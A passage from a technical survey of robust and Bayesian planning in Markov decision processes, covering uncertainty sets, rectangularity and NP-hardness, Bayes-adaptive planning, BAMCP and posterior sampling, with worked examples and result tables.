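Derman and colleagues tested agents on a choice between a certain reward of 0.14 and several actions that gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. They changed this probability during the run, from 0.001 to 0.8, then 0.1, then 0.9. The robust agent's uncertainty set included every probability from 0 to 1, so it always took the 0.14. That was the right choice at 0.001 and 0.1, but at 0.8 and 0.9 it earned on average 0.66 and 0.76 less per episode than it could have. In a second test, they lengthened the pole in a balancing task partway through training, and the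 robust agent never regained its earlier score. Another robust agent, which received a bonus for trying actions of uncertain value, recovered.

New results change a robust agent's plan only if someone uses them to build a smaller uncertainty set. Updating the set as data arrive should help, but Shapiro, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observe in *Episodic Bayesian Optimal Control with Unknown Randomness Distributions* that most robust methods fix it beforehand. In their inventory simulations, even a robust method with a shrinking set approached the best achievable cost much more slowly than a Bayesian method. They suspect that the robust method's set adapted too slowly to the observed demand.

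### Measured losses in ordinary return

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, measured how much return robust policies give up in two small simulated problems. In one, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five states of health, earning 10, 8 or 6 per period until the patient dies. In the other, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out in eight stages. The uncertainty sets were s-rectangular, and they limited both the change in each transition probability, to at most $\tau$ from its estimate, and the total change in each state. The returns below are scaled so that the plug-in policy earns 100 when the estimate is exactly right.

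| Problem | $\tau$ | Robust policy, estimate correct | Plug-in policy, worst case | Robust policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.05 | 91.5 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Patient | 0.07 | 91.4 | 37.4 | 44.4 |
| Patient | 0.09 | 89.6 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Machine | 0.05 | 99.3 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Machine | 0.07 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 97.8 | 85.5 | 86.6 |

For the patient, the robust policy lowered ordinary return by 9 to 10 points and raised worst-case return by 6 to 7 points. For the machine, it lowered ordinary return by 0.7 to 2.2 points and raised worst-case return by 0.2 to 1.2. The loss was larger than the gain in all six rows, so the robust policy makes sense only for someone who gives the worst case a good deal of weight.

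Comparing policies by their return under the estimated model favours the plug-in policy, which is optimal for that model by definition. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore also tested the policies on 10,000 random models in which every probability could be off by up to $\tau$. Random errors rarely combine in the way an adversary would choose, and for the machine at $\tau=0.09$ the plug-in policy still averaged 97.6, against 95.8 for the robust policy. For the patient, they compared the rectangular policy with a second robust policy, whose uncertainty set links the health states through shared factors. The second policy averaged 82.1 at $\tau=0.05$ and 73.8 at $\tau=0.09$, while the rectangular one averaged 74.5 and 64.9.

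### When caution pays

Real conditions can still be much worse than the estimate. When Derman and colleagues raised the rover's failure probability above 0.2, an agent that explored but ignored the worst case kept heading for the goal and scored lower than the robust agent, which stayed away. If an opponent chooses the conditions, or they may change after the agent is in use, past frequencies are a poor guide and a plan for bad conditions can work better.

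Irreversible failures are another reason for caution. Expected return already counts the rewards an agent loses by failing early, so irreversibility alone does not justify planning for the worst case. But critics who complain that robust agents never learn assume that the agent survives its experiments. If one trial can end the process and nobody can say how likely that is, trying the action to find out may be the mistake to avoid. This practical argument is separate from the axioms that some theorists offer in support of caution.

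Excess caution also fades as data accumulate. *Safe Learning-Based Control of Stochastic Jump Linear Systems* (2019) gives two bounds on the L1 radius, and both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. In the 50-state example, 10,000 samples per pair instead of 100 would reduce the radius from 0.93 to 0.09. A smaller set also reduces the harm from rectangularity, because the adversary has fewer options in each state. If the traveller learned that $q$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the rectangular worst case would be 0.9, and the robust traveller would take the trip. However, more data reduces caution only about actions that the agent keeps taking or for which someone else supplies data.

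A planner can also treat the radius as a setting to adjust. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, then added worst-case planning without retraining. When they changed the mass of the robot's torso, increasing the radius helped it cope. Settings from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, and performance declined at 0.12. The same planning method without an adversary was less robust. A radius chosen this way no longer has a stated probability of covering the true model. The choice also depends on which test conditions the planner expects to resemble real use, so tuning brings back a judgement the uncertainty set left out, about which models are likely.

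## Why realistic uncertainty sets are hard to compute with

To avoid needless caution, a planner could choose an uncertainty set containing only parameter combinations that can occur together. Such a set usually links several states, because the same wind, bearing or infection affects many of them. With these links, the robust Bellman equation no longer holds, and nobody has found a replacement that is fast in every case.

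### One parameter, conflicting worst cases

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately for each state. For the traveller's two-leg trip, the minimum is at $q=0.2$ for the first leg and $q=0.8$ for the second. The equation still has exactly one solution, 0.4, but no single $q$ gives the trip that value.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the equation's solution is instead the worst case over the rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. For any fixed policy, this value never exceeds the true worst-case value, so it is still a valid guarantee, though possibly a very loose one.

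Shared parameters also make the best action in a state depend on where the process might have started. In the earlier example with two equally likely starting states, the agent did best by gambling half the time in the second state. If it always started in the second state, the adversary would set $p=0$ and the agent should refuse the gamble, so no policy is best for both starting distributions. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex uncertainty sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee a single policy that is best for every starting distribution, whatever the rewards and the discount factor.

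### NP-hardness

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. NP includes many routing, packing and scheduling problems for which nobody has found a quick method, and most researchers believe that none exists.

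The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate another NP-hard problem into it. Grand-Clément does this for the task of finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem: given $n$ towns and a set of one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? The translation works as follows:

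1. Each town is a state. The agent has only one action, so it has nothing to decide. It starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there.
2. The adversary chooses the probability of each road out of each town. The probabilities on the roads into each town must also sum to one.
3. The adversary wants to keep the agent away from home. Under the rule on incoming roads, the agent spends equal time in the long run in every town it can reach from home, so its visits home are on average at most $n$ steps apart.
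4. Because of discounting, regular gaps of $n$ steps give the agent less than irregular gaps with the same average. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It equals that number only if every gap lasts exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns.

With five towns and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case value is 2.44 if a round trip exists and higher otherwise. A quick way to compute worst-case values would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The rule on incoming roads makes the problem hard because it links the towns. If one town sends all its traffic to a neighbour, no other town can send any there. Without that rule, the set would be rectangular and the adversary would face an ordinary MDP.

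Even approximate solutions are hard to compute in general. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) cites an earlier proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best worst-case return to any desired accuracy for all non-rectangular sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* shows that finding a policy within a certain fixed error of the best one is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities form an sa-rectangular set and only the costs are linked across states.

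Links between uncertain rewards cause much less computational difficulty when the transition probabilities are known. The return is then linear in the rewards, because each reward is weighted by how often the agent collects it. Grand-Clément shows that standard optimisation methods can solve this case without assuming rectangularity. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because they multiply along a path.

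Some worst-case criteria remain hard to optimise when the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true model, is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets.

### Why the best policy may need memory

If the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, the agent gains nothing from remembering the past. But if states share an uncertain parameter, what happens in one state is evidence about the others, so memory can raise the worst-case return the agent can guarantee.

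An example from Grand-Clément amounts to betting on a light that is red with probability $p$ each day and green otherwise. The agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and never changes. Each day it sees the colour and bets on whether tomorrow's will be the same or different. The reward is −1 for a wrong bet, 0 for a correct bet on "same", and 1 for a correct bet on "different".

The best policy without memory bets on "same" two-thirds of the time and loses 1/3 a day on average, whatever $p$ is. A better policy makes its first two bets the same way, then treats the second day's colour as the more common one. If that colour was red, it bets on "same" on every later red day and on "different" on every later green day. From then on it loses $p(1-p)$ a day on average, which is at most 1/4. With $\gamma=0.9$, the guaranteed total rises from −3.33 to −2.66.

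Memory also makes the search for a policy much larger. With two states and two actions, there are about two million possible histories after ten steps. An agent that accepts a small loss can ignore the past after some point, but that point may come late. With $\gamma=0.98$ and rewards between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément's argument guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the agent plays optimally, with full memory, for the first 308 steps.

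### Which sets the Bellman equation can solve

NP-hardness of the general problem leaves open whether some useful class of non-rectangular sets still works with the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and colleagues looked for all sets for which the equation gives the correct worst-case value of every stationary policy, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. They found that a closed set has this property exactly when it satisfies a condition they call simultaneous solvability:

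$$\bigcap_{s}\;\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_{a,s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s,a,s')\;\neq\;\emptyset\qquad\text{for every }V.$$

The condition requires that, for any choice of numbers $V(s,a,s')$ assigned to the possible moves, at least one model in the set minimizes the weighted sum of those numbers at every state. The two-leg trip fails this condition. If each success is assigned 1 and each failure 0, only $q=0.2$ minimizes the sum for the first leg, and only $q=0.8$ minimizes it for the second.

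If the condition holds, a single model attains the minimum in the Bellman equation at every state, so the solution is the policy's value under a model in the set. The converse follows from the case where the discount factor is zero and the policy chooses every action equally often. The Bellman equation then consists of these separate minimisations, and it can be correct for all rewards only if a single model solves all of them.

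Among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular sets meet this condition. For any choice of one corner from each state's set of distributions, there is a $V$ that makes each chosen corner the only minimiser for its state.[^corner] The condition then requires the combination of these corners to belong to the set. Because a convex set contains all mixtures of its members, it must contain every combination of distributions, one from each state's set. The same argument for state-action pairs leads to sa-rectangular sets.

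[^corner]: Some corners of a curved set are not the only minimiser for any $V$, but they are limits of corners that are.

The result is about sets for which the equation gives the right answer for all rewards. In a particular problem, the equation can still give the right answer for a non-rectangular set, as it does for the machine with the bad bearing.

### Factor models

One popular way to link states is to build all the transition probabilities from a few shared distributions, or factors. An r-rectangular set has the form

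$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal W^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, and the adversary independently chooses each factor $w^i$ from its set $\mathcal W^i$. For example, a clinic might assume that each patient's response to a drug is a mixture, with known weights, of three typical patients' uncertain responses.

These sets work with the Bellman equation if rewards do not depend on the next state. The adversary then chooses each factor to lead to next states with the lowest possible value, and a state's value is the same wherever the agent came from. The worst choice of a factor is therefore the same in every state that uses it.

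For the same reason, the links do not change the worst-case value of a stationary policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that every stationary policy has the same worst-case value over an r-rectangular set as over its rectangular extension. They also construct broader families of sets, such as ones with uncertain weights as well as uncertain factors, and find the same equivalence. Factors can still be a convenient way to describe what a planner knows, but in these cases they do not make the worst case less severe.

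This finding changes how to interpret the patient simulation in the previous section, where a policy based on shared factors did better than a rectangular one. The rewards there depended only on the patient's current state and dose, so the rectangular extension of the factor set would have produced equally good policies. The shared-factor policy did better because, in each state, the factor set allowed different distributions from the rectangular set used in the simulation.

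If rewards do depend on the next state, even one factor can make the problem NP-hard. The betting example already has this form, with the chance of red as its only factor. In Grand-Clément's proof, which he found with the help of ChatGPT, the states are people, and each step draws the next person from the same unknown distribution. The agent earns 1 whenever the next person is a stranger to the current one or is the same person again. The adversary does best by drawing evenly from the largest group of people who all know each other. If that group has $m$ members, the agent earns only when the same person comes up twice in a row, which has probability $1/m$. The worst-case value therefore determines the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find.

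### Limits on the number of deviations

The previous section's cap on unusual days also rules out implausible combinations. Whether the cap makes planning easier depends on what the agent can see. Mannor and colleagues prove that planning is NP-hard if the adversary chooses in advance which states will deviate from the estimate, even when each state's possible distributions are only the mixtures of two given ones.

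The problem becomes manageable if the adversary decides as it goes along and the agent sees each deviation. The planner then adds the number $j$ of deviations still available to the state. For $j\ge1$ the equation is

$$v(s,j)=\max_a\min\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat P_{sa}}\big[r+\gamma v(s',j)\big],\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\mathbb E_{p}\big[r+\gamma v(s',j-1)\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary either keeps the estimate, which leaves its budget unchanged, or uses one of its $j$ remaining deviations. When $j=0$, it must keep the estimate. With 64 states and a cap of 11 deviations, the planner has $64\times12=768$ combinations of state and $j$ to consider, which is easy.

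Requiring the agent to see each deviation is more of a problem. A shopkeeper can tell a rush from a normal day, but when a machine breaks overnight, its owner cannot tell whether the chance of a breakdown that night was the usual 3% or had risen to 10%.

The same researchers later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. As the agent learns the probabilities in the states it has visited, the set of possibilities for the remaining states can take at most $k$ different forms. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, and a set that allows at most $K$ deviations has $k=K+1$. The planner adds the current form to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. However, $k$ can be very large for some sets, and the agent must again observe the probabilities themselves. The method also assumes a finite number of steps and no repeated visits to a state, and Grand-Clément sees no clear way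 to extend it to infinite horizons.

### One error budget for the whole model

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that limit the total error of the model:

$$\mathcal P=\big\{P:\ \|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta\big\}.$$

With $p=2$, the norm measures straight-line distance, treating all the transition probabilities as one long list of numbers, so the set is a ball. Its rectangular extension is more like a cube, whose corners are models with large errors everywhere at once. Kumar and colleagues point out that the ball fills an exponentially smaller fraction of the extension's volume as the number of states grows.

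Comparing the two sets by volume exaggerates their difference, since a worst-case plan depends on the worst model in the set rather than the number of models. Suppose that errors in 128 state-action pairs reduce the return equally and that their effects add up. The worst-case loss over the extension is then $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11, times the worst-case loss over the ball. Even this ratio overstates the ball's advantage, because each pair in the extension gets the whole budget $\beta$. A ball large enough to contain the true model must allow for the errors of all the pairs together, so its radius also grows with the number of pairs. A rectangular set built directly from the data can use a much smaller radius for each pair.

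The known proof that approximation is NP-hard uses sets with many flat faces, one for each constraint of another hard problem. A ball with $p>1$ has no such faces, and a ball with $p=1$ is defined by a single overall limit, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the proof does not apply to these sets. There may still be no quick method, and they call the problem only "potentially tractable".

Their method treats the ball as a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among state-action pairs. Within each of these sets, the worst model shifts every next-state distribution in the same direction $k$, by an amount $b_{sa}$ that depends on the pair. The adversary therefore only has to choose $k$ and $b$, and the worst-case return of a policy $\pi$ is

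$$J^\pi-\max_{b,k}\;\frac{\gamma\,\big(\sum_s k(s)\,v^\pi(s)\big)\big(\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,b^\pi(s)\big)}{1+\gamma\sum_s k(s)\,v_b^\pi(s)}.$$

Everything in this formula comes from the estimated model. $J^\pi$ is the policy's return in that model, $v^\pi$ its value function, and $d^\pi$ the discounted number of visits to each state. $b^\pi$ averages the shifts over the policy's actions, and $v_b^\pi$ is the value function the policy would have if those shifts were its rewards. The numerator is large when the adversary moves probability away from valuable states and uses its budget in states the agent visits often. In experiments, the resulting algorithms clearly outperformed brute-force search.

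The formula requires a radius small enough that no probability in the set becomes negative. A plug-in estimate often assigns zero probability to some next states, and then no positive radius is small enough unless the planner excludes those states. The formula also evaluates only one policy at a time, so the planner has to search for a good one.

### Gradient methods and long-run averages

Policy gradient methods can do this search. They find the worst model for the current policy, change the policy slightly to do better under that model, and repeat. According to Kumar and colleagues, they reach an error of $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, even for non-rectangular sets, so halving the error takes up to 16 times as many steps. This guarantee assumes the worst model is known at every step, but finding it is the NP-hard part. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward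 Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that some gradient methods find the worst model exactly, but "at significant computational cost".

The same paper shows that an agent doesn't have to compute the worst case if it cares only about its average reward over an unlimited time. Any learning algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than time can then serve as the basis of an optimal robust policy. Such an agent loses less and less per step as it learns, so its long-run average reward approaches the best possible for whichever model is true, including the worst one.

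This approach ignores the reward lost while learning, which discounting would count. The standard regret guarantee for UCRL2, for example, assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other in finite expected time. This assumption excludes the irreversible failures that make caution attractive.

### What hardness does not rule out

A planner who wants a method that works for any rewards must choose between a rectangular and a non-rectangular convex uncertainty set. With a rectangular set, the Bellman equation gives the exact worst case and a policy that needs no memory, but that worst case may combine parameters that cannot occur together. A non-rectangular set can exclude those combinations, but then the Bellman equation may give the wrong value, the best policy may need memory, and no known method is fast on every problem.

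NP-hardness describes how the most difficult problems behave as they grow, so a particular problem may still be easy to solve. Grand-Clément and colleagues explicitly do not claim that non-rectangular problems are impossible to solve. If all the uncertainty comes from one shared parameter, a planner can approximate a policy's worst case with little computation by evaluating the policy at 100 values of that parameter and taking the lowest result. With ten shared parameters, a grid with 100 values per parameter would have $10^{20}$ points.

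A planner can also check how much the links matter before modeling them. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, and the policy's return under any model in the set gives an upper bound. For the machine with a bad bearing, the return under the worst bearing equals the lower bound, so the rectangular calculation is exact. For the two-leg trip, the bounds are 0.4 and 1, and a better calculation could change the decision.

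## Planning with a probability distribution over the unknown parameters

Links between states, which make worst-case planning hard, need no special treatment under a prior. The two-leg trip is worth 1 for every $q$, so it is also worth 1 under every prior on $q$. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) call the usual non-Bayesian treatments of model error either very conservative or computationally infeasible, and see Bayesian methods as a promising alternative. But a Bayesian planner that accounts for future learning must plan for everything it might learn, which also takes a lot of computation.

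### Adding the belief to the state

The Bayes-adaptive MDP is an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Each of its states, or hyperstates, is a pair $(s,b)$ of a physical state $s$ and a belief $b$, which is the agent's current probability distribution over models. For a given hyperstate and action, the planner finds the possible next hyperstates as follows:

1. Average the transition probabilities over the belief $b$ to get the probability of each next state $s'$.
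2. For each $s'$, apply Bayes' rule to get the belief $b'$ that the agent would hold after seeing that move.
3. Treat $(s',b')$ as the next hyperstate.

The planner therefore knows the exact probabilities of moving between hyperstates, even though it does not know the transition probabilities of the real system. In principle, any method for ordinary MDPs can then find the best policy, known as the Bayes-optimal policy.

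With a Dirichlet prior for each state and action, the belief reduces to a table of counts $\phi$. The entry $\phi_{sas'}$ is the number of moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, both observed and imaginary. As *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) notes, these counts hold everything in the history that matters for the belief. The Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s,\phi)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi_{sas'}}{\sum_{x}\phi_{sax}}\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v\big(s',\,\phi+e_{sas'}\big)\Big],$$

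where $e_{sas'}$ adds one to the count for the move just made.

*Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, by Duff and Barto, gives an example with two states and two actions, where each action either leaves the system in its current state or moves it to the other. Every transition count starts at one, so staying and moving each have an initial estimated probability of 1/2. If the agent takes action 1 in state 1 and the system stays there, the estimated probability of staying the next time rises to 2/3. The counts for the other three state-action pairs do not change.

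Accounting for future belief updates when planning can change the decision. After the machine survives twenty nights, the counts are 21 and 1, and the probability that it survives the next night is 21/22. If it survives, the probability for the following night rises to 22/23, then 23/24, and so on. The chance of surviving $t$ more nights is the product of these fractions, $21/(21+t)$, which is also the posterior average of $q^t$. The machine is therefore worth its posterior average value of 21.8, so the owner turns down the offer of 17. Using 21/22 for every future night would value the machine at 15.5, and the owner would accept.

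Duff and Barto credit the idea of planning with a distribution over unknown parameters to Bellman and Kalaba, who in 1959 proposed dynamic programming on pairs of a physical state and a summary of past observations. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which began as an MIT thesis, is a book-length treatment of the subject. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which introduced the robust MDP, also covers the Bayesian problem and uses robust planning to bound its value. The Bayes-optimal return is at least the best worst-case return, because the worst-case policy earns at least that much under every model in the set. It is at most the best return possible under the most favourable model.

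In *Optimal learning* (2002), Duff uses the name "Bayes-adaptive" and develops approximate methods that keep the full Bayesian model. Rigter describes the Bayes-adaptive MDP as a special kind of partially observable MDP, one where the agent cannot see the whole state and the hidden part is the true model. Rigter also adds caution to the Bayesian objective.

### The ten-round example with learning

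The earlier comparison of the safe action (always 0.5) with the risky one (1 with probability $p$, where $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.9) covered only plans that never switch actions. A simple adaptive rule is to try the risky action once, keep taking it after a success, and switch to the safe action for the rest of the game after a failure.

If $p=0.9$, the trial succeeds with probability 0.9, and the rule earns $1+9\times0.9=9.1$ in total. If the trial fails, the rule earns $9\times0.5=4.5$. The expected total is $0.9\times9.1+0.1\times4.5=8.64$. If $p=0.2$, the same calculation gives $0.2\times2.8+0.8\times4.5=4.16$.

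| Policy | Expected total if $p=0.2$ | Expected total if $p=0.9$ | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Try once, then decide | 4.16 | 8.64 | 6.40 |
| Bayes-optimal | 4.52 | 8.60 | 6.56 |
| Best policy for an agent who knows $p$ | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The simple rule is not exactly optimal because it uses only the outcome of the first round. The Bayes-optimal policy also plays safe after a failure in the first round. After a success, it continues with the risky action but switches to safe if the next two rounds both fail. This switch lowers the expected reward slightly when $p=0.9$ and raises it by more when $p=0.2$. A worst-case planner would still always play safe, since no policy can earn more than 5 on average when $p=0.2$.

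An agent that can react also needs less confidence that $p=0.9$ before trying the risky action. With a weight of 40% on $p=0.9$, the simple rule earns $0.4\times8.64+0.6\times4.16=5.95$ on average, so the agent should now try the risky action. The rule beats always playing safe when the weight on $p=0.9$ is above about 19%, while always taking the risky action does so only above 43%.

### Why exploration needs no bonus

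Suppose the risky action has succeeded once and failed once. The probability that $p=0.9$ is then 36%, and the risky action's expected reward is 0.452, which is less than the safe 0.5. With eight rounds left, the Bayes-optimal policy still takes the risky action, because a success would show that the risky action is probably the better one. This policy earns 4.74 on average over the eight rounds, against 4 for always playing safe. With the same belief in the last round, the agent would play safe, since it could no longer use anything it learned.

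The Bellman equation includes this gain in the value of the next hyperstate. Information is worth exactly the extra reward it makes possible later, so a separate bonus for exploring would count the same gain twice. How much the Bayes-optimal policy explores also depends on the time available. If the game had eleven rounds, the policy would try the risky action again after a first-round failure. Control engineers use the term dual control for problems like this, where actions both earn reward and produce data.

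Problems with a single physical state, known as bandit problems, have an efficient exact solution if the agent discounts future rewards over an unlimited horizon. Each uncertain action has a Gittins index, which depends only on the agent's belief about that action. The index equals the sure reward per round that would make the agent indifferent between that reward and the uncertain action. The best policy always takes the action with the highest index.

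*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example with $\gamma=0.95$ in which two actions have nearly equal value. One gives a certain reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, whose posterior has counts of 17 successes and 19 failures and a mean of 0.472. The uncertain action's Gittins index is 0.5044, which is above 0.5, so the agent should take it. Doing so gains only 0.004 on a total of about 10.09.

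### The cost of exact planning

A common test problem, the Chain, has five states in a row and two actions. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2, and the other reverses these probabilities. Returning to the start earns 2, and the far end earns 10.

For an agent that knows nothing about the structure of such a problem, the belief is a table of $5\times2\times5=50$ counts. Ten observed transitions can spread over 50 counts in

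$$\binom{59}{10}\approx 63\text{ billion}$$

ways. This is an upper bound, because each transition has to start in the state where the last one ended. From one known starting state, ten steps allow at most $10^{10}$ sequences of actions and outcomes, and some of these lead to the same counts. But twenty steps allow $10^{20}$ sequences, and researchers usually run the Chain for 1,000 steps.

Planning takes much less computation if the planner knows how the parameters are related. If a single unknown slip probability governs both actions in every state of the Chain, the belief depends only on the number of slips, so ten transitions lead to only 11 possible beliefs. The ten-round example is also small. The agent learns nothing from the safe action, so it never gains by postponing a trial, and the planner needs to consider only 55 combinations of past successes and failures.

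With richer priors, even one update can take a lot of computation. A Dirichlet prior can be updated by adding to counts, but most other distributions have no simple formula for the posterior, so the planner has to approximate it at every hyperstate. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* still describes the integrals in Bayes-adaptive value iteration as computationally demanding.

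### Averaging over models without memory

A planner can avoid this enormous state space by giving up on learning and looking for the best policy that depends only on the current state and the time. The planner lists several possible models, weights each one, and maximises the weighted average return. Even this problem is NP-hard, according to earlier work by Steimle and coauthors cited in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* by Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues.

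Evaluating one such policy is easy, since the planner only has to compute its return in each model. Choosing the actions is difficult because the best action in a state depends on how likely each model is, given that the system has reached that state, and this depends on the actions chosen earlier. The planner therefore can't work backwards from the last step as in an ordinary MDP. With five states, two actions and ten steps, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, deterministic policies.

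Steimle and colleagues solve such problems by discarding whole groups of policies that cannot contain the best one. They found that considering several models mattered most when the models differed a lot, and that planning with the average model was often nearly as good when they were similar.

Giving up memory can also greatly reduce reward. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), which applies Bayes-adaptive methods to reasoning in language models, gives an example of a branching path of depth $T$. One of its $2^T$ endpoints holds a reward of 1, and the agent can return to the start after each attempt. An agent with memory tries the endpoints in turn and always finds the reward. A policy that takes the same branch every time has a chance of only $1/2^T$, or about one in a thousand for $T=10$. Random choice without memory does much better, and with time for 1,024 attempts it would find the reward about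 63% of the time.

### Searching over sampled models

Guez and colleagues developed an approximate method, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), that plans only from the agent's current hyperstate. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Draw one complete model from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a future in that model. At each point already in the tree, choose the action that maximises $Q+c\sqrt{\log N/N_a}$, where $Q$ is the action's average simulated return so far, $N$ the number of visits to that point, $N_a$ the number of times the search chose the action there, and $c$ a constant.
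3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. Use the simulated return to update the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. The square-root term only directs the search towards actions that have had few simulations. Despite its resemblance to an exploration bonus, it adds nothing to the estimated rewards.

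The method never updates the belief during a simulation, which saves most of the computation. The models used in the simulations that reach a given node still follow the correct posterior distribution, because a model rarely reaches that node if it makes the observations leading there unlikely. In the ten-round example, half of the simulations use $p=0.9$ and half use $p=0.2$. Among those with a success in the first round, $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 82%, use $p=0.9$, which matches the posterior probability of $p=0.9$ after one success.

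Guez and colleagues proved that the method converges to the Bayes-optimal decision as the number of simulations grows. They also generated each part of a sampled model only when a simulation needed it, which made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. The table compares total rewards on four problems, with each method using its best settings within a limit of 0.25 to 1.5 seconds of planning per step.

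| Method | Double loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3, a tree search using upper and lower bounds | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS, which combines several sampled models optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BEB, the average model plus a bonus | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |

The advantage was small on the easy problems and large on those where the agent had to plan many steps ahead. In the maze, an older method that estimates the value of information one step ahead scored 818, but that result came from an earlier paper that did not report planning times.

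The method also worked on an infinite grid where each row and column has its own unknown effect on the chance of a reward, so one observation gives information about many other cells. It earned more reward with the correct prior than with a prior that swapped the row and column parameters.

The main weakness is that the convergence proof does not establish how many simulations are enough. The search can take a long time to find a good policy if it starts with several steps that look unattractive. Choosing between nearly equal actions, as in the decision with an index of 0.5044, also takes many simulations, although a wrong choice there does little harm. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends the method to continuous states and to tasks with rules about the order of events, and notes that solving these problems exactly is still often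 intractable.

### Acting on one sampled model

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, plans without searching over beliefs. The agent draws one model from the posterior, finds the best policy for that model, follows it for a while, and then draws again from the updated posterior. Each draw requires solving one ordinary MDP. The agent tries actions whose effects it is unsure of because they are optimal in some of the sampled models.

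However, the agent doesn't consider whether it will learn anything from an action, or whether it will have time to use what it learns. In the first round of the ten-round example, it draws $p=0.2$ half the time and takes the safe action, so it learns nothing about $p$. In the last round, if it assigns 36% probability to $p=0.9$, it takes the risky action 36% of the time, although the safe action has the higher expected reward.

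Drawing a new model at every step can also keep the agent from carrying out a longer plan. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes a row of states with a reward at one end, where the agent starts in the middle without knowing which end that is. Each sampled model is equally likely to put the reward at either end, so the agent moves left or right at random. If each end is ten steps away, the agent takes 100 steps on average to reach one of them. The Bayes-optimal policy picks a direction and reaches an end in ten steps.

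An agent can avoid this by following each sampled model for longer, but then it responds more slowly to new evidence. Guez, Silver and Dayan observed this drawback in a task based on records of 8,124 mushrooms. The agent saw a mushroom's features and could eat it or ignore it. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5 and eating a poisonous one gave −15, so eating at random would lose about 4.6 per mushroom. Posterior sampling did worse when it kept each sampled model for many steps than when it drew a new one at every step.

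In the same task, BAMCP had a positive average return even when it started with no data, and even though the mushrooms were not drawn from its statistical model. Posterior sampling with the same model earned less. Starting with labelled examples increased its return, but it still earned less than BAMCP.

### Adding a bonus for exploration

Another approach is to plan with the posterior mean model and add a reward bonus for actions the agent knows little about. In Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), the bonus is proportional to $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ counts the observed uses of the action in that state plus the imaginary uses that represent the prior. The planner again has to solve only one ordinary MDP at a time. The bonus stands in for the value of information, which the mean model leaves out.

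Adding an exploration bonus requires choosing its size. If the bonus is too small, the agent may never discover a good action, and if it is too large, the agent keeps testing poor ones. Guez and colleagues found that BEB performed best with a different bonus on each problem, while BAMCP did well on all of them with the same search constant.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, change how the bonus enters the reward. Let $E$ measure the agent's uncertainty about an action, and let $u$ be $E$ divided by its largest possible value. The agent then plans with

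$$(1-u)\,\hat r+u\,E,$$

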